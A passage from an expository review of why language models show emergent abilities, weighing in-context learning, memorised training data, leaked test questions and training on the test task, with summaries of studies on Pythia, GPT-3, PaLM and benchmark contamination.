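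The gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training, then stayed about the same, and it was similar in all the models that could copy well. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning can handle new material but still depends on the statistics of the training text, and that further scaling is unlikely to remove this dependence.

### Why in-context learning grows

By the scale-based definition, copying is itself an emergent ability within the Pythia family. The three smallest models, with 14, 31 and 70 million parameters, scored 3.0%, 1.6% and 4.8% on the ten-token sequences. Extrapolating from those scores would not have predicted 51.8% at 160 million parameters or 99.3% at 410 million. The answer is a single token, so the jump does not come from multiplying the chances of getting each token of a long answer right.

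The ability also appeared suddenly during the training of the largest Pythia model. It was almost absent at step 512 and clearly present at step 1,000. The log-probability of the correct token, a continuous metric, also rose sharply between those steps. No versions of the model were saved in between, so the change may have been less abrupt than it looks.

Niu and colleagues describe in-context learning as predictable because its more complex forms developed gradually. Translation of single words improved steadily with model size, and they fitted a curve to the scores but did not use it to forecast how a larger model would perform. Performance on the swapped-capitals task fluctuated considerably during training. Their results show that some kinds of in-context learning improve smoothly, but not that someone could have predicted when each kind would become useful.

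Copying also stops improving at far too small a model size to explain most of the emergent abilities in the catalogue. Pythia models copy almost perfectly at 410 million parameters, whereas GPT-3 needed 13 billion to begin adding three-digit numbers. If in-context learning explains that later threshold, some more complex form of it must still be improving at larger sizes.

Studies of network internals also suggest that in-context learning has several components. Yang and colleagues, as described by Berti and colleagues, found that models process abstract patterns in three stages: early attention heads turn words into variables, middle heads continue the pattern of variables, and late heads turn the result back into a word. They found this process in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but not robustly in GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion. Most of the middle heads were different from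 those that earlier researchers had linked to simple copying.

Zucchet and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, offer a reason why such mechanisms might form suddenly. They studied networks that must learn to attend to a few relevant tokens. Focused attention helps the other parameters learn, but attention cannot become focused until those parameters have learned something useful. Progress in each speeds up the other, so performance stays flat for a long time and then jumps. The flat period was shorter when the relevant token appeared several times in the prompt, so training data could affect when in-context learning appears, independently of model size.

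In-context learning can disappear with further training. Singh and colleagues observed this in a two-layer network, which gradually replaced it with a strategy that relied partly on associations stored in its parameters. They prevented the change by making one example in each prompt exactly match the question. It is unclear how often anything similar happens in large language models, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that in-context learning is a single capacity that only grows with training.

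To establish that in-context learning explains emergent abilities, researchers would have to measure it separately and show that it predicts when each ability appears. Otherwise, saying that a model's in-context learning became strong enough only restates that the model began to succeed. A test like Copain could provide that measure if researchers ran it on models of many sizes from one family and also tested the knowledge each task requires.

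### Reasoning models

Berti and colleagues question whether the findings of Lu and colleagues still apply, because models have since improved so much. They cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4% on GSM8K and o3's 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. o3 is a *reasoning model*, trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

Supporters of the in-context learning explanation already accept that post-trained models do well without examples, so high scores from these extensively post-trained models do not refute it on their own. The scores do make it harder to dismiss what post-training adds. The evidence that instruction tuning and in-context examples have similar limits comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters and a short period of instruction tuning, so it is weak evidence about the effects of much longer training on reasoning problems.

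Bonial and colleagues extend the argument to reasoning models under the name *context-directed extrapolation*. In their view, a model solves tasks by extending patterns from its training data, and the prompt determines which patterns it uses. Post-training shapes those patterns and lets an instruction select them without examples. They exclude systems that use tools or act as agents, so their account does not cover many current uses of language models.

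They support their view partly with tests on which models do badly. In one, models had to spot social blunders in short stories. The best models, two versions of Flan-T5 (a model family from 2022), scored 0.40, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. In another, models did worse at familiar tasks when the rules were changed, such as arithmetic in base 9, although they still beat chance. The first result is too old to show what current models cannot do. The second suggests that familiarity helps, but people who know how to add in base 10 are also slower and less accurate in base 9.

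Bonial and colleagues also say that it would count against their account if a model kept solving new problems on tests that rule out any help from patterns in its training data. Recent models have proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before, so they can do more than repeat known answers. A defender of the account could still call such a proof an extension of patterns in earlier mathematics. Unless researchers specify in advance how far a problem must be from the training data, almost any success would be compatible with the account.

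## Whether memorised training text explains emergent abilities

Bonial and colleagues propose that a model works by extending patterns in its training data. If so, it may depend on that data closely or loosely. At one extreme, a larger model would do better only because it had memorised more of the text, and its emergent abilities would be remembered answers.

### Recall, frequency and general rules

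Researchers use "memorisation" to mean more than one thing. One is *verbatim recall*, where a model reproduces a passage from its training data. Another is *frequency dependence*, where a model does better on questions if related text was common in its training data, even if it never saw the questions themselves. A model that has instead learned a *general rule* does equally well on common and rare cases.

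Suppose the training data contains "24 + 36 = 60". An evaluator changes the numbers to make two sums that are not in the data, 24 + 38 and 83 + 79. The numbers 24 and 38 occur in many other sums in the data, while 83 and 79 occur in few.

| What the model relies on | 24 + 36 (in the data) | 24 + 38 (new, common numbers) | 83 + 79 (new, rare numbers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim recall | right | wrong | wrong |
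| Frequency of related text | usually right | often right | often wrong |
| A general rule | right | right | right |

Real models can fall between these rows. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that models learn sums as a series of shortcuts, each linking a few digits of the question to one digit of the answer. For example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 100 remembered combinations are enough to get that digit right every time. A model could use memorised pieces like these to solve sums it has never seen.

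Memorising whole sums is much harder than learning to calculate them. In a control experiment, *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) replaced the correct answers in the training data with random ones, so that no rule could help. The model needed 1,000 passes through the data to get 87.8% of the training problems right, far more than it needed to learn real addition and multiplication. It also got no better at problems outside the training data.

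The most direct test of recall is to train one model with a passage and another without it. If both complete the passage equally well, the first model did not need to have seen it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) considers this more rigorous than checking whether a model can reproduce a text, because some texts are easy to guess. But retraining a large model for every passage would cost too much, so studies of large models usually rely on how often text appears in the training data.

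### Counting phrases in the training data

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, measured how much the performance of the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, depends on how often relevant text appears in their training data. These models suit the study because their training corpus, the Pile, is public and searchable.

1. Take short phrases from the questions and the correct answers, and pair those with related meanings. In translation, one such pair is "results of the vote" and "resultados de la votación".
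2. Count the documents in the Pile that contain both phrases, and divide by the number of times the question phrase occurs.
3. Record the probability that the language model gives to the answer phrase.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the results of steps 2 and 3. A value of 1 means that they put the phrase pairs in the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Task | Correlation with frequency | Change as models grow |
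| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | strongest, reaching more than 0.35 | rises |
| MMLU, subjects that mostly need knowledge | reaches more than 0.25 | falls |
| MMLU, subjects that mostly need reasoning | generally weaker | falls |
| WMT, translation | not significant at any size | none measurable |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | not significant at any size | none measurable |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on trivia because they memorise more, and on the other tasks because they generalise more. They found that larger models produced more phrase pairs in translation that never occur together in the Pile, and that on GSM8K, larger models' rankings of phrase pairs differed more from the Pile's.

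The conclusion about trivia is the better supported of the two, although a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in rank. In a separate check that also supports this conclusion, Wang and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents had reduced the loss on test answers, using 50 documents per question. The effect was largest for TriviaQA, where it rose slightly with model size, and smallest for translation.

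The case for generalisation is weaker because Wang and colleagues treat a low correlation as generalisation, and a low correlation can have other causes, including failure at the task. All the Pythia models scored below 5% on GSM8K, so their results are little help in explaining how a model succeeds at mathematics. The new phrase pairs in translation are also hard to interpret, since the small models could hardly translate and would have produced few valid pairs of any kind.

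*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports a different trend in the same model family. When the researchers trained Pythia models further on new material, larger models memorised it faster but were slower to extend what they had learned to related categories. The experiment covers only the first 1,000 steps of extra training, so the larger models may have caught up later. The result is still evidence against a general rule that larger models memorise less and generalise more.

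### Facts that appear all at once

A correlation that rises gradually with size does not explain a sudden jump. Gu, Lyu and colleagues produced a jump by training models on facts that could only be memorised (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025). They invented biographies of people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects of study and employers, so a model could not work out any of these details from a person's name. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models with the Pythia design from scratch on the mixture.

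The table shows how many facts a model with 70 million parameters completed correctly after training on 32 billion tokens. The training data included 320,000 biographies. Each score is the average of three training runs, and guessing would score about 0.4%.

| Biographies' share of the training text | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts completed correctly | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

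Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fixed the share of biographies and varied the model's size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. With a smaller share of biographies, the jump came at a larger size.

This jump also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so the scoring rule did not create it. Too little training does not explain the small models' failure either. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and it had still memorised almost none of them.

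The model also had enough space to store the biographies, which contain roughly 15 million bits of information. Earlier experiments suggest that models can store about two bits per parameter, or about 140 million bits for this model. That estimate may be low, since *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that earlier studies stopped training too soon to reach models' full capacity.

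### How limited capacity produces a jump

Gu and colleagues explain the result by treating training as a packing problem, in which a model's limited capacity is used in whatever way lowers the average loss most. The most useful patterns in web text, such as common grammar, lower the loss a lot, and each further pattern lowers it less. The biographies all appear equally often, so every unit of capacity used for them lowers the loss by the same amount.

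Suppose the first six units of capacity spent on web text lower the loss by 10, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the facts take up three units that each lower it by 2.5.

| Model's capacity | Units used for web text | Units used for facts | Facts learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 100% |

The model with a capacity of 4 could store all the facts, but using that capacity for patterns in web text lowers the loss more. The next larger model learns all the facts, because the remaining patterns in web text would lower the loss less than the facts do. If the facts were twice as common, each unit of capacity used for them would lower the loss by 5, and the model with a capacity of 4 would learn two-thirds of them.

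The average loss does not predict the sudden jump from knowing none of the facts to knowing all of them. Each extra unit lowers the loss by no more than the one before, so the loss falls smoothly even across the jump.

The account also predicts that a model can learn more facts when some are removed from its training text. With fewer biographies in the same share of the text, each one appears more often and becomes more valuable to store. Gu and colleagues tested this on a model with 410 million parameters that had learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. It learned 39.8% of the facts in the remaining biographies when they kept 720,000, but only 1.2% when they kept 800,000.

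In the mathematical version, the loss on web text follows a power law with exponent α, and M is the model's capacity. A fact is worth learning only if its frequency in the training data exceeds a threshold, where

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

To test this, Gu and colleagues used biographies that appeared in the training text at widely varying frequencies and found the rarest ones each model could learn. They predicted that this rarity would grow as model size raised to the power 1.28, and measured an exponent of 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

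A developer could therefore foresee the jump, but only by measuring which more common facts each small model knows and extrapolating the threshold, because the small models' scores on the facts in question are all near zero. The relationship is much looser in real models. Gu and colleagues used it to estimate the size of GPT-4 from the obscurity of the facts it knew, and got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% range from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

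### Rare tasks

Competition for capacity can affect skills as well as facts. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added new tasks of varying frequency and complexity to the training data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

Gu and colleagues' theory assumes that training finds the best use of a model's capacity, but it does not describe how. Huang and colleagues studied the learning process in small artificial networks by withholding a rare task for many steps and then presenting a batch of examples. The smaller networks learned a little from each batch, but updates for the common tasks overwrote it before the next batch. The larger ones had already learned the common tasks well, so those updates were weak, and what the networks learned about the rare task accumulated.

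The small networks could have represented any one of these tasks if they had not also had to learn the others. A small model can therefore be large enough for an ability and still lack it because of what else is in the training data. This may be one reason fine-tuning a small model on a single task can succeed where prompting it fails.

### Memorised data and worked examples

Earlier evidence linked memorisation to in-context learning. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, tested whether worked examples help a model by bringing out text it has memorised. They took 200 items from the training portion of each of four public datasets that GPT-4 had probably seen, gave it the first part of each item, and asked it to write the rest. They counted an item as memorised if GPT-4's text matched the original exactly or almost exactly.

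Without examples, GPT-4 completed 11% to 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. With 200 examples of other items, it completed 24% to 75%. Golchin and colleagues compared these percentages with GPT-4's accuracy on the actual tasks, using 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 examples. The correlation was between 0.88 and 1.00 on three datasets and −0.30 on the fourth, RTE.

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, since each is based on only five data points. Accuracy and completions would also correlate strongly if examples improved each for separate reasons.

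Some of the matches may also be guesses. One item from WNLI, the dataset with the highest correlation, begins "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful", and the model has to supply a second sentence that follows from it. The correct completion is "Pete is very successful." Someone who had never seen the dataset could write this after reading a few examples of the format. A comparison with newly written items would show how many matches require memory.

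GPT-4 was also more accurate on the items it could complete than on the others, which is harder to explain by the number of examples. But sentences that are easy to complete may also be easy to classify. Since the study tested only one model, it cannot show whether memorisation explains improvement with scale.

Later work has ruled out memorisation as the full explanation. Niu and colleagues showed that models can copy random sequences from a prompt, which the models cannot have memorised. The researchers accept that memorisation may still explain part of why examples in the prompt improve results on public datasets.

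### Why frequency does not prove recall

The copying results also show why a correlation between accuracy and frequency in the training text is ambiguous. Models copied common tokens more accurately than rare ones, even though the sequences were new. Familiar tokens are easier to process in any task, so higher accuracy on them does not by itself show that a model memorised the answers.

More text about a subject also gives a model more chances to learn a rule. Gu and colleagues showed this with the task of finding the largest of 30 numbers. There are 10⁶⁰ possible lists, so a model can't rely on recalling lists from its training data. Accuracy again stayed low until the task's share of the data, or the model's size, passed a threshold. One model with 70 million parameters reached 60% on new lists after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples. A frequency threshold can mark the point at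 which a model learns a rule.

Wang and colleagues' definition also allows the opposite mistake, counting memorisation as generalisation. A model that had memorised every answer perfectly would give each one a probability close to 1, whether it was common or rare, so the correlation they treat as a sign of memorisation would vanish.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that this kind of correlation rose during training, peaked, and then levelled off or fell slightly, while most of the improvement on TriviaQA came after the peak. The study suggests that models were by then using longer stretches of context, which counts of short phrases do not capture.

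### Which abilities memorisation explains

Memorisation is the best explanation for how models answer questions about isolated facts, because nothing else could supply the answers. But it rarely makes scores on such questions jump. The jump in Gu and colleagues' work depended on a large set of equally common facts. Real facts vary enormously in frequency, so models learn them at different sizes and the average score rises smoothly as models grow. Gu and colleagues also expect jumps to be less visible in mixed data.

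Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed. The quality of the references rose smoothly, following an S-shaped curve based on the model's size and the number of papers on the topic. Together, these explained 60% of the variation among 16 models from four families. The smallest models mostly invented references, so a test limited to obscure topics could still show a long flat stretch before any improvement. The smooth rise fits the BIG-bench results, where sudden improvement was more typical of multi-step tasks than of knowledge tasks.

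Recall of specific passages doesn't explain well how models solve those multi-step tasks. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimated which training documents influenced a model's answers. Factual answers depended heavily on a few documents. Answers to mathematical questions depended less on any single document, and the same documents tended to influence answers to different questions that needed the same method. The model seems to have learned the method from many demonstrations. How often those demonstrations occur could still determine the size at which a model learns the method, as it did for finding the largest of 30 numbers.

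MMLU mixes both kinds of question. Scores jumped most in the humanities and social sciences, as one would expect if larger models had stored more facts. But stored facts do not explain why scores rise so abruptly, because the models Madaan and colleagues studied already had some of the knowledge while still scoring at chance on the ordinary test.

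## Whether leaked test questions explain emergent abilities

A model can use a fact from its training text wherever that fact comes up, but recalling the answer to a particular test question does little beyond raising its score on that test. If larger models are better at recalling leaked answers, some abilities that seem to emerge with scale could result from the leak.

### Forms of contamination

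*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Most benchmarks are public, so copies end up on websites and in code repositories, which developers collect as training text. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) counts any leak that gives information about the correct answer to at least one test question, whether the leaked text is an exact copy, a paraphrase or a translation. It does not count questions leaked without answers, although some other researchers do.

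Exact copies of test questions seem to raise scores most when they include the answers. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) added translation tests to the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Adding sentences paired with their translations raised BLEU scores by up to 30 points on a 100-point scale. Adding only the original sentences or only the translations had smaller and less consistent effects.

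The evidence is mixed on whether training on paraphrased test questions helps models answer the originals. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrased MMLU questions in the pretraining data did not help. But *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on rephrased test questions had a large effect. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which further training on translated versions of English benchmarks improved scores on the English originals.

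### How researchers look for leaks

Developers usually search the training text for strings that also occur in the test:

1. Split each test question into overlapping sequences of n tokens.
2. Look for each sequence in the training text.
3. Give each question a contamination score, such as the share of its tokens that fall within a matching sequence.
4. Set aside the questions above some cut-off and calculate the model's accuracy on the rest.

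Methods for detecting leaked questions vary widely. GPT-3's developers flagged a question if a single sequence from it matched the training data, while PaLM's developers flagged it only if more than 70% of its sequences matched. GPT-4's developers checked three random 50-character strings from each question.

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain from leaks by subtracting a model's accuracy on the clean questions from its accuracy on the whole test. If a model scores 70% overall and 60% on the clean questions, the estimated gain is 10 points. For the largest Llama 1 model, with 65 billion parameters, they estimated a gain of 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks.

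They conclude that many developers' searches missed leaks that mattered. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a search for 10-token sequences found matches for 33.8% of the questions, and a search for 8-token sequences found matches for 67.9%. Searches for shorter sequences also match stock phrases, such as "a mosaic with chips of". Searches of this kind don't reliably find paraphrases and don't find translations at all.

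The estimated gains may be too high. Questions that share phrases with the web could be easier for other reasons, and Singh and colleagues chose the search method and cut-off that gave the clearest gain on each benchmark. They also found matches for Big Bench Hard questions in the Pile, a corpus from 2020, when Google's researchers were only beginning to collect BIG-bench tasks. Many of those matches probably came from common phrases or older material that the tasks reuse.

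Researchers without access to a model's training text can look for leaked test questions in what the model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which four base models were allowed to keep writing after they had answered a benchmark question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test and their answers. In one case it wrote the next four HumanEval problems in order, including a typo in the original. It reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

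Exact matches this long are hard to explain without a leak, although a model that does not recite a test may still have seen it. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of those questions without the leak.

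### How a leak could imitate emergence

Suppose a test and its answers appear a few times in the training text of every model in a family, but only the largest model retains them as training continues. The largest model will then score well while the small ones score at chance, even though none of them can do the task.

The training of the early model families could have made this more likely. GPT-3's developers trained every size on the same amount of text, so the 1.3-billion-parameter model had 231 tokens per parameter and the largest had 1.7. PaLM's ratio fell from 98 at 8 billion parameters to 1.4 at 540 billion. A model with more training text per parameter has more opportunity to forget leaked questions, so the largest models were probably the most likely to retain them.

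If leaks explain emergent abilities, three things should follow:

- the gain from a leak should grow with model size;
- models should do better on tests older than their training data than on newer ones;
- scores should fall on freshly written questions of the same kind.

### Adding test questions to the training data

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of model size by adding questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, to the models' training text. They repeated some questions more often than others and left out 10,000 for comparison. The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

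| Parameters | Questions held back | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

With four copies of each leaked question in the training data, the gain in accuracy grew from 6 points in the smallest model to 16 in the two largest. With 144 copies, every model answered nearly all the leaked questions correctly, and the smaller models gained more because they had started lower. When Bordt and colleagues trained every model on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points at 124 million parameters and 20 at 1.6 billion.

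These results confirm that larger models can benefit more from a small leak, but the scores rise gradually with size. Scores can jump more sharply on tests that require a written answer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues added between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems, to the training text of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Accuracy stayed close to that of models without the leak with up to 10 copies, then jumped almost to the maximum at around 100.

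The loss on the correct solutions improved much earlier. With only one copy, almost all the models had a lower loss than the fitted scaling law predicts for an uncontaminated model of any size. With a leak, accuracy can therefore stay flat while the loss improves, and then jump, much as it does in the published cases of emergence. However, the jump in this experiment came from adding copies, and the experiment did not show a similar jump between model sizes.

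The contaminated models had learned very little mathematics. When Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy was at most 0.04% at every model size they report. The models failed to recall memorized solutions more often when the solution was long or when they chose their next tokens more randomly. Raising that randomness to a common setting cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and by about 2 in lightly contaminated ones.

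Larger models give similar results. In the translation experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues, the gain from full sentence pairs was on average 2.5 times as large at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion. Languages that were almost absent from the rest of the training data showed no measurable gain, so a model may need some ability in a language before it can benefit from a leak.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues randomly chose which test questions to add to the training data and how often, for models of the same two sizes. The larger model needed fewer copies to memorise a question. With 100 billion tokens of training, a single copy raised accuracy on three tests, including HellaSwag. Scores on other questions from the same tests mostly did not improve, and on WinoGrande they fell.

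Further training on new text can remove the effect of leaked test questions. Bordt and colleagues found no measurable gain from 12 copies of the questions in a 124-million-parameter model after 15 times the usual amount of training. They also report that such a model can forget 144 copies. But in a replication with a newer model, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that 144 copies still had a measurable effect after a similar period of further training.

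Larger models do not always retain leaked test questions better. In the experiments with MATH, extra training on new text weakened the effect of leaked copies in the smallest model only when there were 32 or more, but in a model with 93 million parameters it weakened the effect of even one copy. The effect of a leak also depends on the number of copies, the amount of other text and when the leak occurs, so model size alone is not enough to predict it.

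### Tests newer than the training data

*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) compared 12 models on 16 classification datasets, giving 192 pairs. In 136 pairs, the dataset came out before the developer collected the model's training text, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. Models were much more likely to beat the majority baseline (the score for always giving the most common answer) when the dataset was older than their training text. The newer datasets were apparently not harder, since the accuracy of fine-tuned models was unrelated to the datasets' release dates.

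For 5 of the 56 newer pairs, the model could write an example of the task on request, which Li and Flanigan took as a sign of contamination. Among the remaining 51, only one model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

That result is less striking than it seems. All five excluded pairs involve the three newest OpenAI models in the study, and a capable model might invent an example of a task it had never seen. The open models that remained were weak, and on average scored close to the baseline even on older datasets. A comparison between two OpenAI models is more persuasive. From text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on newer ones, whereas a general improvement should have raised both.

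More recent work shows that comparing models' scores on material from before and after their training cutoffs can give different results depending on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write multi-step questions based on research papers, and other models did no worse on papers published after their cutoffs. But on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the papers' abstracts, scores mostly dropped after the cutoff. A test can therefore show no drop even when the models have seen some of the source papers. A drop can also come from memory of the papers rather than leaked questions, since these questions were new and could not have leaked.

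### Rewritten versions of known tests

Another way to check for leaks is to change the details of familiar questions. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated this for mathematics. For each problem, a language model writes a template and two programs, one that picks suitable new values and one that calculates the answer. A problem about giving away 2 of 5 apples, for example, can become one about giving away 17 of 60.

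They tested 16 models on the original and new versions, with five attempts at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.3%, and every model did worse. The drop on the 2025 AIME, which had been public for less time, was half as large. Scores hardly changed on Beyond-AIME, a set of similarly hard but less widely used problems, which suggests that rewriting alone did not make the problems harder. Scores also hardly changed on GSM8K, but this does not rule out leaks there, because these models could solve such easy problems without having seen them.

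Scores also fell on modified programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment that changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Leaks are only one possible cause, because practice on similar tasks could have the same effect and some changes may have made the tasks harder.

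Even so, the models kept most of their original performance in both experiments. Cheng and colleagues found an average accuracy of 70% on the new AIME problems. If the models had only been recalling leaked answers, their accuracy should have been near zero, as it was for the contaminated models on MATH.

### Jumps on questions that could not have leaked

The studies of test dates and rewritten questions measure how much leaks inflate the scores of finished models, but not how an ability appears as the models in a family get larger. The experiments that add test questions to the training data do compare models of different sizes, but they show only what a leak can do, not whether leaks caused the published jumps. A direct test of emergence would look for a jump on questions that the models could not have seen.

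In their 2023 study of scoring rules, Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on new problems adding two four-digit numbers, and the largest model was still far more accurate than the smaller ones. There are 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers, so leaked answers are very unlikely to explain its high accuracy.

The copying experiments by Niu and colleagues rule out leaks more firmly, because the sequences were random and accuracy still jumped between two of the small Pythia models.

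Dates also rule out leakage for GPT-3 on many BIG-bench tasks. According to Li and Flanigan, the original GPT-3's training data ended in October 2019, and Google's researchers began collecting tasks in 2020. Questions that contributors wrote for the benchmark could not have been in that data, although some tasks reuse older material. GPT-3 still showed jumps on several of the benchmark's tasks.

The same argument does not rule out leaked test questions for PaLM, a later model family that accounts for most of the BIG-bench tasks classed as emergent. None of these studies checked whether the jumps remain when all three PaLM models are tested on rewritten versions of those tasks.

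### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot recall a leaked answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues mention a 2025 benchmark that uses unsolved questions for this reason. The clearest case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's model Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

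The training data could have contained useful methods and partial results, but not a proof, so leaked answers cannot explain everything current models do. But this evidence comes from one system working with a mathematician, and it does not show how the ability grew with scale. To find out, researchers would have to give smaller models from the same family the same problem and the same human help. They would also need models whose training data predates the proof, since later models may have been trained on it.

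## Training on the kind of task being tested

Training can also prepare a model for a test without including any of the test's questions. Similarly, students who work through old exam papers learn what kind of answer earns marks, which helps them answer new questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such training in language models *training on the test task*. The term covers any use, during training, of knowledge about the tasks that evaluators will set.

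Training on a leaked question mostly raises a model's score on that question, but practising a task's form can raise its score on every question of that form, including ones not yet written. Deleting leaked questions from the training data does not prevent this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider such practice cheating. They compare it to high-altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare.

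The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo put instruction data into their pretraining text, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like questions and answers. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 tailored their pretraining text to tests less directly, by using benchmark scores to choose the mixture. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate method, in which a program scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and the developer keeps only the top tenth of the text. Models trained in these ways still count as base models, so a base model may already have been trained on the kind of task being tested.

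### Two ways to ask a multiple-choice question

The form of a question can matter a great deal. One question in *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is whether the Earth's core is mainly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the *multiple-choice format*, the prompt lists the four options with letters, and the model has to give B (iron) a higher probability than A, C or D. In *likelihood scoring*, also known as the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as the next piece of text, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Long answers are less probable because they contain more tokens, so evaluators usually correct for length.

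Likelihood scoring is close to what a model does in pretraining, while the multiple-choice format also requires it to match an answer to a letter. Gu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 1.7 on MMLU in both formats as it trained. Its likelihood score rose above chance early on, then levelled off. Its multiple-choice score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs by the usual formula, then rose well above the likelihood score.

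A jump in MMLU scores can therefore mark the point where a model learns to answer with letters, as the repeated training runs also suggested. If so, training on questions with lettered options should make the jump come earlier.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention practices like these at about that time. For each benchmark, they fitted the equation

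A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

where

- A is the model's accuracy;
- C is its pretraining compute;
- c_e is the point of emergence, the value of log C at which accuracy starts to rise;
- α is the rise in accuracy for each further unit of log C;
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones;
- θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute;
- r is the score that guessing would earn.

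For example, suppose r is 25%, accuracy starts to rise at 10²² FLOPs, each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, and θ is 7 points. An older model with 10²³ FLOPs would score 45%, and a newer one with the same compute would score 52%. The equation gives newer models the same lead at every amount of compute, so it cannot show whether they start to improve earlier or improve faster.

At equal compute, newer models scored an average of 7.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. All 56 models were then fine-tuned on the same data for each benchmark and tested again. The MMLU data was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and the GSM8K data was about 600,000 examples of mathematical reasoning. After fine-tuning, the two groups differed by only about half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant.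 The older models had gained much more from fine-tuning, and many rose from chance to well above it.

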